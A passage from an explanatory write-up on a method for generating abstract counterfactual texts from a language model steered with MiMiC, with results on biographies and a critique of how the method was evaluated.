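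1. Infer the noise behind the original occupation. Only noise values that lead to "surgeon" under the original probabilities remain possible.
2. Apply this noise to the steered model's probabilities to predict the new occupation $y'$. With Gumbel noise, it is still "surgeon" 25% of the time.
3. Generate texts with the steered model and give each text $a'$ a weight according to how well it fits the predicted occupation:

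$$P(a' \mid y', s') = \frac{P(y' \mid a', s')\,P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')},$$

where $s'$ stands for the prompt and the steered model. Averaging over the possible values of $y'$ gives the distribution of counterfactual texts. The wording can change freely.

Whatever their cause, the method prevents only accidental changes of occupation, so three quarters of the surgeons in the example still become nurses.

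Pona and colleagues tested the method by steering GPT-2 XL from male to female with MiMiC and giving it the first eight tokens of each of 250 biographies. In one version, a classifier they had trained on Bias in Bios assigned each text to one of the 28 professions. In the other, GPT-4o mini proposed topics for the sampled texts and assigned each text to one of them. They compared both versions with replaying the noise for every word.

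| Measure | Professions: abstract | Professions: word by word | Topics: abstract | Topics: word by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable category changed | 4% | 40% | 12% | 38% |
| Original category more probable than in ordinary steered texts | 98% | 59% | 98% | 73% |

For most biographies, the abstract counterfactuals were also more similar to one another than the word-by-word ones were (78% with professions and 81% with topics).

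The drop from 40% to 4% is large, but the measure makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. It counts a profession as unchanged if it remains the most probable one across the samples, even if many individual samples describe another. The same classifier also selects the texts and judges them, so its errors can go unnoticed. In the paper's example, a reporter's biography becomes one of a woman with a law degree who is managing editor of a weekly column. The classifier labels her an attorney, and the paper presents this as a failure of the word-by-word method.

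The low rate also suggests that steering seldom changed which profession was most likely. If it had often done so, the method would have reproduced those changes, because its counterfactuals average out to ordinary steered texts. Many of the changes in the word-by-word texts may therefore have come from the wording diverging rather than from steering systematically favouring particular professions.

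Selecting texts by profession could undo the steering, since texts about a mostly male profession may be more likely to contain "he". Pona and colleagues checked this by comparing pronouns over the same biographies. They found similar distributions with both methods and concluded that such reversals are rare, but they show the comparison only as a chart, without percentages. Combining all professions could also hide reversals among surgeons or software engineers, where the risk is greatest.

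They did not measure fluency. The selected texts come from the steered model, so the method does not repair any damage that MiMiC does to the writing. It also does not preserve other details. In the printed example, the abstract counterfactual is still about a journalist, but she works for a public broadcaster and has reported "on eight continents".

The researchers name computing time as the method's most important limitation. If only 2% of steered texts fit the predicted occupation, it takes about 50 attempts on average to produce one that does. A map fitted within occupations should reduce this number, because more of its texts would keep the original occupation. The two remedies could therefore work well together, but none of these studies combines them or compares them on the same biographies.
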